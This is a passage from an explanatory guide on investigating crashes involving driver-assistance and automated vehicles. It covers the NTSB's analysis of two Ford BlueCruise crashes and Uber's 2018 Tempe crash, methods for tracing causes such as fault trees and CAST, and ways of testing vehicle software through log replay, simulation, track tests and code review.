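Records from the modules inside the car are fairly easy to align because the crash triggers the modules. The NTSB treated the trigger as the moment of impact and counted backwards from it. The sampling rate limits the precision of this method. At 72 mph, a car travels 21 feet between samples taken five times a second.

Telematics messages carry a time of day. Investigators matched them to the time stored in the driver-monitoring module, which put the Philadelphia crash at 3:16:11 a.m. They could then place a distraction alert 26 seconds before the impact.

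The police report gave the time of that crash as 3:20. The NTSB used the car's time, which was four minutes earlier, and did not explain the difference. The emergency response began at 3:21, so the police time may be when someone reported the crash. The difference doesn't affect the order of events in the last few seconds, but it matters when investigators compare the car's data with phone records. The driver made a five-second call at 3:07, nine minutes before the crash by the car's clock and 13 by the police report. By either time the car was already on, because its first telematics message came nearly 16 minutes before the crash. The driver told police she had joined the motorway about 3.4 miles back. That distance takes less than three minutes at the speeds the car recorded, so she probably made the call before she reached the motorway.

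A 911 centre's record of the car's call might have provided an outside check on the car's clock. The car began calling about two seconds after the impact, and Ford thought the call might have gone to a centre across the state border in New Jersey, but the NTSB did not review the records of the centres there.

Speed readings also depend on when they were taken. The 911 message was set to report a crash at 64 mph, while the airbag module recorded 72.4 mph. The NTSB thought the car might have measured the lower speed just after the impact, which would make the two figures compatible. The BlueCruise module recorded the speed falling to 68.5 mph within 0.2 seconds.

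The NTSB's preliminary report gave the time of the San Antonio crash as about 9:50 p.m., and the final report changed it to 9:48. The preliminary time was slightly too late, because the police dispatcher received a 911 call at 9:49.

### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The BlueCruise module stored details of one vehicle at a time, the one it took to be ahead in the Ford's lane. It combined camera and radar data to produce these values:

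| Seconds before impact | Ford's speed (mph) | Distance to vehicle ahead | Sideways offset | Recorded type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | 71 m | 4.65 m right | Moving |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | 71 m | 5.05 m right | Moving |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | No vehicle | No vehicle | Moving |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | 15 m | 0.45 m left | Stationary |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | 8 m | 0.75 m left | Stationary |
| 0 | 72.3 | 0 m | 0.95 m left | Stationary |

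Speed and distance show that these records describe two cars, rather than one that moved away and then stopped. At about 71 mph the Ford covered 32 metres a second, so two seconds before impact it was 64 metres from the Elantra. The vehicle it had detected was 71 metres away, just beyond the Elantra, and well to the right. The road curved right, which at the curve's original radius accounts for about 1.4 metres of the offset. The remaining 3.2 metres is roughly the width of one lane, so the vehicle was in the centre lane, and the second sample shows it still moving right. The NTSB concluded that it was probably the Genesis.

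The module also calculated that the Ford would reach this vehicle in 7.3 seconds. Closing 71 metres in that time means the Ford was about 22 mph faster, which implies the Genesis was travelling at about 49 mph. This estimate is rough, because at that rate the gap should have shrunk by two metres between the first two samples, but the module recorded 71 metres both times.

The stationary vehicle in the records is consistent with the Elantra. The Ford travelled about 13 metres in the last 0.4 seconds before impact, and the recorded distance at the start of that interval was 15 metres. That difference is small, since the Ford moved more than six metres between samples. From 0.4 to 0.2 seconds before impact, the recorded gap shrank by seven metres while the Ford travelled 6.4, about as close a match as readings in whole metres allow. A gap that closes at the Ford's speed means the object ahead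 was stationary. The Elantra's airbag module also recorded a speed of zero for the last five seconds.

The rows in between are the easiest to misread. The module stores "Moving" by default when it has detected no vehicle, so the word means nothing there. The module also recorded "No vehicle" during the second in which the Ford went from about 51 metres behind the Elantra to about 19, so that entry doesn't mean the lane was empty. The camera image from one second before impact shows a car in the lane and what looks like a person beside it.

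The system gave each detection a confidence score from 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5. Every score recorded in the two seconds before impact was 0. The system requested a collision warning in the final 0.2 seconds, too late to help. The module stores only the request, so nobody knows whether the driver received the warning.

The NTSB could not determine from two seconds of data how long the driver had to see the Elantra. The road gave an unobstructed view of at least 524 feet (160 metres), or about five seconds at the Ford's speed, but the Genesis may have blocked it. If the Genesis pulled out just before the record began, the Elantra appeared very late, a situation known as a cut-out, but the driver had longer if it pulled out earlier. The driver-monitoring module's record goes back five seconds but does not include the traffic ahead. In San Antonio, the board could rule out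 a cut-out with the help of a witness who had swerved around the Honda and estimated that the Ford hit it 5 to 15 seconds later.

### Measurements and judgements

The recorded values include both measurements, such as speed, and conclusions that the software reached by applying a rule, such as a rating of "attentive."

In San Antonio, the driver's gaze in the last five seconds went as follows:

| Looking at | Duration |
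|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total. Elsewhere the NTSB's report gives the total as at most 0.4 seconds. But the listed glances add up to exactly five seconds, so 0.4 is probably the longest single glance at the road. Throughout this time the system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence.

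The driver was rated attentive because Ford defined distraction as looking away from the road continuously for more than five seconds. A single glance back of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. The gaze samples behind the rating are worth keeping, because an investigator with only the rating would have reported an attentive driver.

Investigators need to read the driver-facing image with the same care. The gaze samples show the driver looking at the screen two seconds before impact. In the image from that moment, his left eye appears closed and his right eye is partly open, as if he were falling asleep, but eyelids also drop when people look down. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

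The telematics data shows that the driver also received distraction alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after looking away for five or eight seconds. The NTSB added these periods to the four seconds he looked away just before the crash and concluded that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. However, the look that set off the first alert began 34 to 37 seconds before the crash, so most of it happened before the last 30 seconds. The records show only that he looked away for at least 10 of those 30 seconds.

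In Philadelphia, the gaze data was misleading. The system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for the whole five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. The image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object in her left hand, with her thumb wrapped around it.

In November 2024 investigators tried to reproduce this in a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan. They matched the steering wheel and a volunteer's position to the image, then had him hold a phone at the top of the wheel and look at it. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot capture an object between the wheel and the windscreen.

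The test shows that looking at a phone could have produced the recorded gaze, but it does not prove that the driver was looking at one. The volunteer was also three inches taller than the driver, so the match was approximate. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but they don't cover app use, and investigators never obtained data from the phone. The NTSB also could not interview the driver, who later faced a charge of DUI homicide, according to Newsday. The board described phone use as likely.

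The programme sends a Telematic Two message when something changes, but a gap in the messages does not prove that nothing did. In San Antonio, the last message came six seconds before impact, and the driver's gaze then switched between the screen and the road five times. Either the programme does not report such short glances or the crash cut off the final messages. In Philadelphia, the last message came 23 seconds before impact and recorded the driver's eyes on the road, but she may have looked away after that.

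The NTSB also had to infer whether Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control was on. A driver can set it to at most 20 mph above the speed limit, which in the 45 mph Philadelphia work zone meant 65 mph. The Ford was traveling at 71 to 72 mph, so the board concluded that the feature was off. But the car's map still held the old 55 mph limit, which would have allowed a setting of 75 mph. The conclusion depends on the camera having read the 45 mph signs. The NTSB thought the camera should have read them, since they were clearly visible, but no recorder stored what it detected.

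### The module that recorded nothing

The NTSB removed the BlueCruise module from the San Antonio car, but it contained no data from the crash. Ford suggested the module might have suddenly lost the power it needed to save the data.

Police body-camera footage showed the Ford's hazard lights flashing when officers arrived, which the NTSB took as a sign that the car still had power. The driver-monitoring module had also kept recording for one second after impact, as designed. In Philadelphia, where the Ford lost more speed in the collision (39.8 mph against 34.2), the BlueCruise module did save data. This evidence counts against a general power failure but does not rule out a brief interruption to one module, because lights flashing minutes later cannot show what happened on a particular circuit at impact. The NTSB could not determine why the data was missing.

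Without that module, investigators cannot tell whether the car detected the Honda. The airbag module shows that automatic braking was switched on but that the car did not request it. The NTSB inferred that the system had detected no hazard. But the San Antonio car may have detected the Honda and given the detection zero confidence, as the Philadelphia car did with a stationary vehicle for which it requested no braking.

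The fact that the cruise control did not slow the car is even less informative, because Ford had designed it to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed to prevent unnecessary braking. The NTSB gives the threshold as above 65 mph, while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), a notice from its defect investigation, says 62 mph or more. Both cars were going faster than either figure.

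### Checking the data against the road

NHTSA also analysed data from the two cars' EDRs and, like the NTSB, found no braking or evasive steering. Their agreement makes a misreading less likely, but both findings come from the same source of evidence. Tyre marks provide a second source. In Philadelphia, the NTSB found none of the marks that emergency braking or swerving typically leaves. In San Antonio, two short parallel marks in the middle of the lane showed where the impact had forced the tyres down, confirming that the Ford had stayed in its lane.

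Investigators also scanned the damaged cars with lasers and fitted the scans together to find how they had collided. The Ford in San Antonio had gone partly under the Honda, whose spare wheel left an impression on the Ford's bonnet. In Philadelphia, the Ford had hit the Elantra off-centre and at a slight angle. Curved tyre marks beyond the stopped cars showed that the Genesis had lost control, which supported the conclusion that it was the moving vehicle in the BlueCruise data.

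Investigators used the other cars' recorders to reconstruct the collisions that followed. The Elantra's front airbag fired 0.16 seconds after the Ford hit the car from behind. Front airbags do not normally fire in rear impacts, so investigators concluded that the Elantra had by then struck the Prius. The Prius's module had no record of the crash, although the impact was strong enough to trigger one. The module records only when the ignition is on, so the car was probably switched off.

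Investigators concluded that the Elantra's driver had been getting out of the car. The car's data alone would have been misleading, because it showed a latched seat belt, which suggests that he was seated. Police photographs showed the belt fastened and tight against an empty seat, and the damage indicated that the door had been open.

Eyewitnesses were less consistent about speed. The driver of the Ford in Philadelphia told police she had been going no faster than 64 mph, while a motorist she had passed estimated her speed at 80 mph. Telematics recorded 77 to 78 mph earlier on the motorway and 71 mph in the last half-minute.

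The Honda in San Antonio was too old for investigators to download its airbag data, so they had to establish by other means whether its lights had been on. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the witness who swerved around the car said that its tail or hazard lights were not lit, but the final report says only that she did not recall seeing any. The Ford's driver did not recall seeing taillights either. But police video showed the Honda's hazard lights flashing after the crash, and a laboratory examination of the rear bulbs found a stretched filament in one of them. A filament stretches if it is hot when a sudden force hits it, so that bulb was lit at impact. It served as both brake and parking light, and the laboratory could not tell which had been on. The NTSB concluded that at least some of the Honda's hazard, tail and brake lights had probably been lit.

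## Finding the causes behind the sequence

The records from San Antonio show that the Ford hit a stationary car at 74.7 mph and that neither the driver nor the Ford itself braked, but they don't show why. To find out, investigators mainly use a counterfactual test, which counts a factor as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it.

Applied literally, the test would make almost everything a cause. The San Antonio crash would not have happened without the motorway, or if the driver had stayed at home. Investigators therefore usually reserve "cause" for an act, omission or failure that passes the test and departs from what should have happened. A condition was also necessary for the accident but was normal, like darkness at 9:48 p.m. A contributing factor has to meet a lower standard. Annex 13, the international rules for aircraft accident investigation, defines it as something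 whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

These categories depend partly on who could have acted. Darkness is a condition when investigators examine a driver's actions, but it may be a cause when they examine those of a city that failed to repair its street lights. The test also does not rank the factors that pass it. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, any one of an attentive operator, working emergency brakes or better software would probably have saved her.

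### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crossing, when a modified Volvo XC90 hit her. Uber's experimental ADS was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline from the car's log:

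| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took Herzberg to be | Where it predicted she would go | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction | Radar detected her |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Lidar, a laser sensor, detected her |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane | |
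| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Began a one-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator turned the wheel |

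The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. After each change, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. As a result, it tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk into the car's path. Investigators would have to test the software itself to find out why it classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, because the log does not record the reason.

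By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid the pedestrian only by braking harder than Uber allowed. This triggered a one-second delay, which Uber had programmed because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alert told her to. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether, and the software calculated that it would not.

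Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash, because Uber also capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how fast it could build up. The car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. If it had braked at once within those limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. If Uber had allowed full braking but kept the delay, the car would have had only 0.2 seconds to use it. Without the delay or the limits, the car might have stopped or hit her very slowly. On that road it needed about 68 feet to stop from 43 mph with full braking, and it had about 73 feet, less whatever it covered while the brakes took hold. An investigator who considered removing the delay and the limits only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

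The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera in the car recorded her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's data showed she had not touched it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

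The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

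Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, while Cruise used two (Fortune, 2019). Supervisors rarely watched the video of operators, but their few checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 people breaking the rule on phone use. Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed roads outside marked crossings, because it used motorised dummies to train operators for this. Arizona did not require companies testing with a person in the car to submit a safety plan or apply for permission.

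The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by methamphetamine. It did not list as a factor the brick path on the central reservation, which looked like a walkway leading to the spot where she crossed. The city replaced the path with rocks after the crash.

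### Methods for tracing causes

The simplest method, the five whys, comes from Toyota's factories. The investigator asks why the event happened, then why that answer was true, and keeps asking until they reach something the organisation can change. Five is only a guide. In Tempe, the investigator might trace the late steering to the phone, the phone to the unwatched video, and the video to the missing safety department. This takes minutes and needs no training. But it follows one chain at a time, so the first answer determines much of the result. An investigator who began with the car's failure to brake would follow the classification errors instead and might never ask about the phone.

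A fault tree can hold several chains. It starts from the accident, called the top event, and works downwards in these steps:

1. List what had to happen for the top event to occur.
2. Join the items with an AND gate if all of them were necessary, or an OR gate if any one would have been enough.
3. Repeat this for each item until reaching basic events that need no further explanation.
4. Work out the cut sets, the combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event.

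The psychologist James Reason instead pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The holes nearest the accident are active failures, such as an operator looking at a phone. Those further back are latent failures, such as a staffing decision made months earlier. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), a guide for the British motoring research body the RAC Foundation, describes a checklist based on this model, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme (HFACS). The analyst sorts each failure into one of four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them likely, supervision, and the wider organisation. Using the same categories makes it easy to compare many accidents, but the original scheme has no level for regulators, such as the state of Arizona.

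Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a matter of control. A legislature sets limits for companies, managers set limits for staff, and a driver or a computer controls the car. Each controller needs feedback to know whether its limits are working. An accident can happen without any part breaking if a controller gives the wrong instruction, gives it too late or has a false picture of the situation.

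CAST, short for Causal Analysis using Systems Theory, is the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident. The analyst identifies the hazard and the limits that should have contained it, then draws the control structure, with instructions running down and feedback running up. For each controller, the analyst works out which action was missing, wrong or late, and why that behavior made sense from the controller's position at the time. Finally, the analyst looks for flaws in how the controllers worked together and proposes changes.

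### Tempe as a fault tree

The top event is the collision. Four things had to happen together, so an AND gate joins them:

- Herzberg walked into the car's path.
- Uber's software did not avoid her.
- Volvo's emergency braking did not act.
- The operator did not act in time.

Because all four were necessary, preventing any one of them would probably have prevented the crash. The tree shows that the car had three safeguards and that all three failed. As an illustration, if each safeguard failed independently once in every 100 emergencies, all three would fail together once in a million. But the Volvo braking was always off while Uber's system drove, which raises the figure to one in 10,000. The operator was looking down about a third of the time, and if she could not react while doing so, the figure rises to about one in 300.

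However, the tree does not show that Uber's management was responsible for the state of all three safeguards. Management had switched off the Volvo braking, accepted the software's limits and left the operator unsupervised. An analyst can add "no safety plan" beneath each branch, but one large problem then looks like three small ones. Fault trees also represent sequences poorly, and the order and timing of the software's classifications mattered in this crash.

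A tidy diagram also cannot make up for wrong facts. Stanton drew a fault tree of the same crash before the NTSB had finished its investigation, and warned that details might change. His report described the street as unlit and suggested better lighting. The NTSB later found that the street lights were bright enough for an attentive driver to see Herzberg.

### Tempe as a failure of control

A CAST analysis covers the same facts but arranges them by who was supposed to control what:

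| Controller | Its task | Failure of control | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Keep road tests safe | Required no safety plan for cars with a person inside | No information about how Uber managed risk |
| Uber's managers | Limit the risks of testing | Removed the second operator and the Volvo braking without replacing what they did | Video of operators, which the company recorded but rarely watched |
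| Operator | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | Watched a phone | No alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Driving software | Detect hazards and avoid them | Left the emergency to the operator | No check on whether she was watching the road |

The fault tree shows the software and the operator failing separately, while the control structure shows how one depended on the other. Uber's design relied on the operator in an emergency, but the car neither alerted her to one nor checked that she was looking. The design could work only if she was already watching the road, and managers did not use the video that would have shown whether operators were.

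An investigator using a fault tree might recommend only banning phones and turning the Volvo braking back on. CAST also supports monitoring the operator in real time, which Uber introduced before it resumed testing in December 2018. By then Uber had also restored the Volvo braking and the second operator, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

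CAST is weaker at showing how much each failure mattered. The NTSB faulted Arizona for having no application process but acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether such state rules work. An application process might have forced Uber to write a safety plan, or it might have approved a plan that overlooked the same risks. The evidence for the phone's effect is much stronger.

Stanton compared eight methods on the Tempe crash, using ratings from three human-factors experts, including himself. CAST covered every level from the equipment to government, but the experts judged it slow and hard to use. They rated the evidence for the reliability of fault trees as high and did not rate CAST on that point. They preferred AcciMap, a diagram that places decisions and failures at levels from the road up to international bodies and links them with arrows. *Models and methods for collision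 analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019), a journal version of the study, also recommended AcciMap. The comparison used one crash, and the authors scored the methods themselves, so it is better evidence of what each method covers than of which one prevents the most crashes.

### Objections to "root cause"

Critics of root-cause analysis argue that where an investigator stops is arbitrary. In Tempe, one could stop at the phone, the unwatched video, the safety culture, Arizona's rules or the race to put driverless cars on the road. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* discusses how subjective the choice of events in a causal chain can be. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* uses the phrase "root cause seduction" for the comfort of believing that there is a single cause to remove. According to the lecture, organisations that believe this treat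 symptoms and have the same accident again.

One reply is that where to stop depends on the purpose of the inquiry. An investigator trying to prevent another crash can stop at a condition that someone has the power to change and whose removal would make another one much less likely. On that basis, Uber's lack of safety management is a better place to stop than commercial competition, which nobody could have been asked to remove. Different bodies will still stop in different places. A defect investigator at NHTSA looks for something wrong with the vehicle, while the NTSB can make recommendations to a state. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that an accident has one root cause, but much weaker against the search for causes worth fixing.

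Hindsight is harder to deal with. Dekker, in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, points out that investigators almost always know more than the people who were in the accident, including which warning mattered and how little time was left. The National Academies give the same caution about investigating chemical accidents. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the events in Tempe were "predictable except for the exact time and place". But the system may have looked safe to the people involved. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Most of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents had involved other drivers running into Uber's cars.

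Investigators can guard against hindsight by asking what each person knew at the time. Gulley (2025), in *Insight from Hindsight*, observes that people in an organisation have often already seen the causes of a serious incident in smaller ones. At Uber, for example, managers had caught 18 operators using phones and knew that people walked across the road between crossings. They could have seen from this that a single operator might miss a pedestrian, even without foreseeing the crash, so criticising them does not depend on hindsight in the way that criticising a split-second decision would.

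The most persistent problem is that investigators tend to focus on the last person who could have acted. That person's mistake is close in time to the crash, easy to describe and often the best recorded, because a camera films the operator's eyes but not the meeting at which managers decided to remove the second operator. When the NTSB testified to the Senate about Tempe, it said that most road deaths could be "directly linked to human error". That may be true, but it partly reflects where investigators stop. Mistakes by the people who designed the car, wrote its software and set the shifts are also human error.

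Leaving the operator out would be just as misleading. Her inattention passes the counterfactual test more clearly than any other factor in Tempe, and she was breaking a rule she knew. The board named her first but still looked further, addressing its six recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, Uber and the association of state motor vehicle administrators.

### The BlueCruise rulings

On 31 March 2026 the board ruled on the two Ford crashes and again put the driver first:

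| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver did not respond to the stationary car because of distraction, probably by the navigation system, stemming from overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving | The driver did not respond to the stationary cars because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone, stemming from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it |
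| Contributing factor involving Ford | The car's automation, including automatic braking, was unable to detect and respond to the stationary car | Ford had not properly integrated its speed control with the automation, which permitted excessive speed |
| Other contributing factor | The Honda was in the centre lane, possibly because its driver was impaired | The Ford driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone |

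The argument for this order is that a Level 2 system will miss things, so the driver has to watch the road, as Ford's manual tells drivers. The NTSB found that both drivers had adequate opportunity to see the hazard and take evasive action. The cars were less likely to brake by themselves. Ford told investigators that, at that speed and in the dark, it would not expect current systems combining cameras and radar to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake. It also said that it balanced missed hazards against false alarms in a way consistent with the rest of the industry. The board agreed that the cars' collision-avoidance systems probably could not have handled either situation.

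That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Ford's sensors were unusually poor, but it does not address the choices Ford could have made differently with the same sensors. Ford let drivers switch off automatic braking while using BlueCruise, and let them set the speed control up to 20 mph above the limit. Its driver monitoring was also less strict than Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, now expects. Euro NCAP wants a warning after three seconds of looking away, whereas Ford's came after five. It also wants one when glances away add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period. The driver must look at the road for two seconds to reset that count, whereas a glance of 0.2 seconds reset Ford's.

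The argument against looking first to the driver for the cause is that people are bad at the task these systems give them. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy cited decades of research showing that people monitor automation poorly and become complacent. She said overreliance had played a role in four earlier Level 2 crashes, beginning with Williston in 2016, and described a 2024 study in which drivers learned the pattern of their car's warnings and did other things between them. She said she avoids lane centring in her own car because she knows she would get distracted. If different drivers keep failing in the same way, the design they share is a more useful place to look for the cause than each driver's character.

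Better monitoring might not have saved anyone in San Antonio, though. The driver received two distraction alerts in the last half-minute before the crash and looked away again after both. Ford's speed control is also less certain to have helped in Philadelphia than the ruling suggests. Even if BlueCruise had required it, the driver could still have chosen 65 mph. The NTSB acknowledged that the speed control would have helped only with a smaller margin above the speed limit.

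The lists of contributing factors are harder to defend than the order. The board listed the failure to respond to a stationary car as a contributing factor in San Antonio but not in Philadelphia, although the Ford there also failed to brake for a stationary car. It may have left this out because it thought the system would have been more likely to work at 45 mph. The board did not mention Ford's driver monitoring or the lack of federal standards in either ruling, although it criticised both in its findings. In its press release, the NTSB (2026) called the monitoring ineffective and urged stronger federal oversight. In Tempe, it had named weak state oversight as a contributing factor.

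The ranking has limited formal consequences. Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and all six new recommendations went to Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation. But a reader who sees only the probable cause will learn that two drivers weren't paying attention, and may conclude that the remedy is better drivers. That is a reasonable place to start for Philadelphia, where the driver was impaired and speeding, but less so for San Antonio, where the driver was sober and Ford's system rated him attentive for the last five seconds before impact. An unranked list, like the one Indonesian investigators published for Lion Air, would have given the driver's inattention and Ford's design equal prominence.

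## Testing why the software acted as it did

An automated car's log, such as the one from Uber's crash in Tempe, can show the software's outputs but often not the reasons for them. To find those reasons, investigators have to test the software. They can rerun it on the recorded data, simulate the crash with something changed, drive an identical car toward a dummy, or read the code.

### Replaying the log

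In a log replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data into the software that was driving and compare the output with the log. If the software repeats its mistake, they can pause it and examine intermediate results missing from the log. If it doesn't, either the test setup differs from the car or the fault depended on something that wasn't recorded, such as an overloaded processor.

To rule out differences in the setup, investigators need these items as they were at the time of the crash:

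| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Software version | A later update may have removed the fault |
| Model weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training | Two networks with the same code but different weights can behave differently |
| Calibration, the measured position and angle of each sensor | An error of half a degree moves a pedestrian 50 metres away by about 44 cm |
| Map and settings | They may determine the speed limit or lane the software assumed |
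| Random seeds, the starting numbers for any random choices | Without them, the same scene can give a different result on each run |
| Processor and message timing | Data that arrives late or in another order can change a decision |

Companies update their software often, so a demand to preserve evidence should cover the software as well as the data. The company will usually have to run the replay. Investigators can check its setup by first asking it to replay an uneventful part of the same drive, where the output should match the log.

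The main weakness of a replay is that the recorded scene does not respond to the software's actions. If the replayed software brakes a second earlier than the car did, the recorded images still show the car approaching at its original speed. Investigators can therefore use a replay to test what the software detected, but not whether earlier braking would have prevented the crash.

### Simulating a different outcome

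Testing why the software acted as it did calls for counterfactual simulation, which re-runs a recorded event with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a version in which engineers rebuild the original scene and run it up to a chosen moment. From there, they let the automated car act differently while the other vehicle stays on its predetermined path.

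Replaying other drivers' recorded paths unchanged keeps the comparison simple but can produce collisions that would never happen. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company simulated what its test cars would have done if their safety drivers had not taken over. In one case the software would have slowed for a pedestrian. The driver behind would probably have slowed too, but a replay of that driver's recorded path could not show this. Waymo concluded that such cases also need a model of how other people react.

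Those models can also be wrong. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that vehicles in two existing crash generators mostly accelerated into a conflict, whereas real drivers increasingly braked. The paper was promoting its own generator, but an investigator using either older generator could still blame an automated car for failing to avoid a move few drivers would make.

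Simulators that learn from video can have the opposite fault and fail to show crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested world models, neural networks that generate video of what will happen next. Companies and researchers train them mostly on ordinary driving, which almost always ends safely. The team took dashcam footage of 100 real crashes and had each model continue it from half a second before impact. Of two existing models, Vista showed a collision in only 9 cases and GEM in only 12. Often the car slowed or left its assigned path, or the vehicle ahead kept pace so that the gap never closed, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

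The team's own model, also trained on crash videos, showed the collision in 86 cases. It also showed a collision in 8% of uneventful clips, compared with 2% for the other two models. The test crashes came from the same collection as its training videos, which probably helped it. The older models' failure to show crashes matters more to an investigator, because almost any change would seem to prevent a crash in a simulator that rarely shows them. A simulator should have to reproduce the real crash with nothing changed before anyone relies on its results for changed conditions.

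### Testing an identical car

A track test uses real sensors, brakes and tyres, so it avoids many of these modelling errors. The test car needs the same hardware, software version and calibration as the one that crashed, and the light and road surface should match those at the crash. Engineers can measure the test car's position to within a centimetre and move a dummy across its path on a low platform that the car can safely drive over.

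Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a test dummy must resemble a real pedestrian to the car's sensors, and that a manufacturer could tune a system to recognise standard dummies but not people in different clothes. So a car that stops for the dummy might still have failed to detect the real pedestrian.

Track tests are also poor at finding rare faults. Drivers complain of cars accelerating on their own roughly once every 1.4 billion miles, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. No test programme could cover that distance, so investigators read the code when Toyota's software came under suspicion.

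### Toyota's throttle software

Toyota had recalled millions of cars because accelerator pedals stuck or caught on floor mats. Some owners thought the electronic throttle, in which software controls how far the throttle opens, was also at fault. Of the 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration that NHTSA identified from 2000 to 2010, 3,054 concerned Toyotas. At the request of Congress, NHTSA asked NASA to examine the electronics, and NASA published *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011).

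Two years later, a jury in Oklahoma heard a different account in Bookout v. Toyota. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer whose team had studied the code in a secure room. Koopman also testified for them.

| | NASA's study, 2011 | Plaintiffs' experts, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
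| Question | Could electronics explain the complaints about Toyotas? | Did a software fault cause this crash? |
| Access | More than 280,000 lines of code, but not the second processor's software | The software of both processors |
| Time and staff | 30 engineers for ten months | A smaller team for well over a year |
| Methods | Automated code scans, model checking, simulation and tests on cars | Code review, memory analysis, a fault tree and a review of how Toyota wrote the software |
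| Conclusion | No evidence that an electronic fault caused large accelerations | A software fault more likely than not caused the crash |

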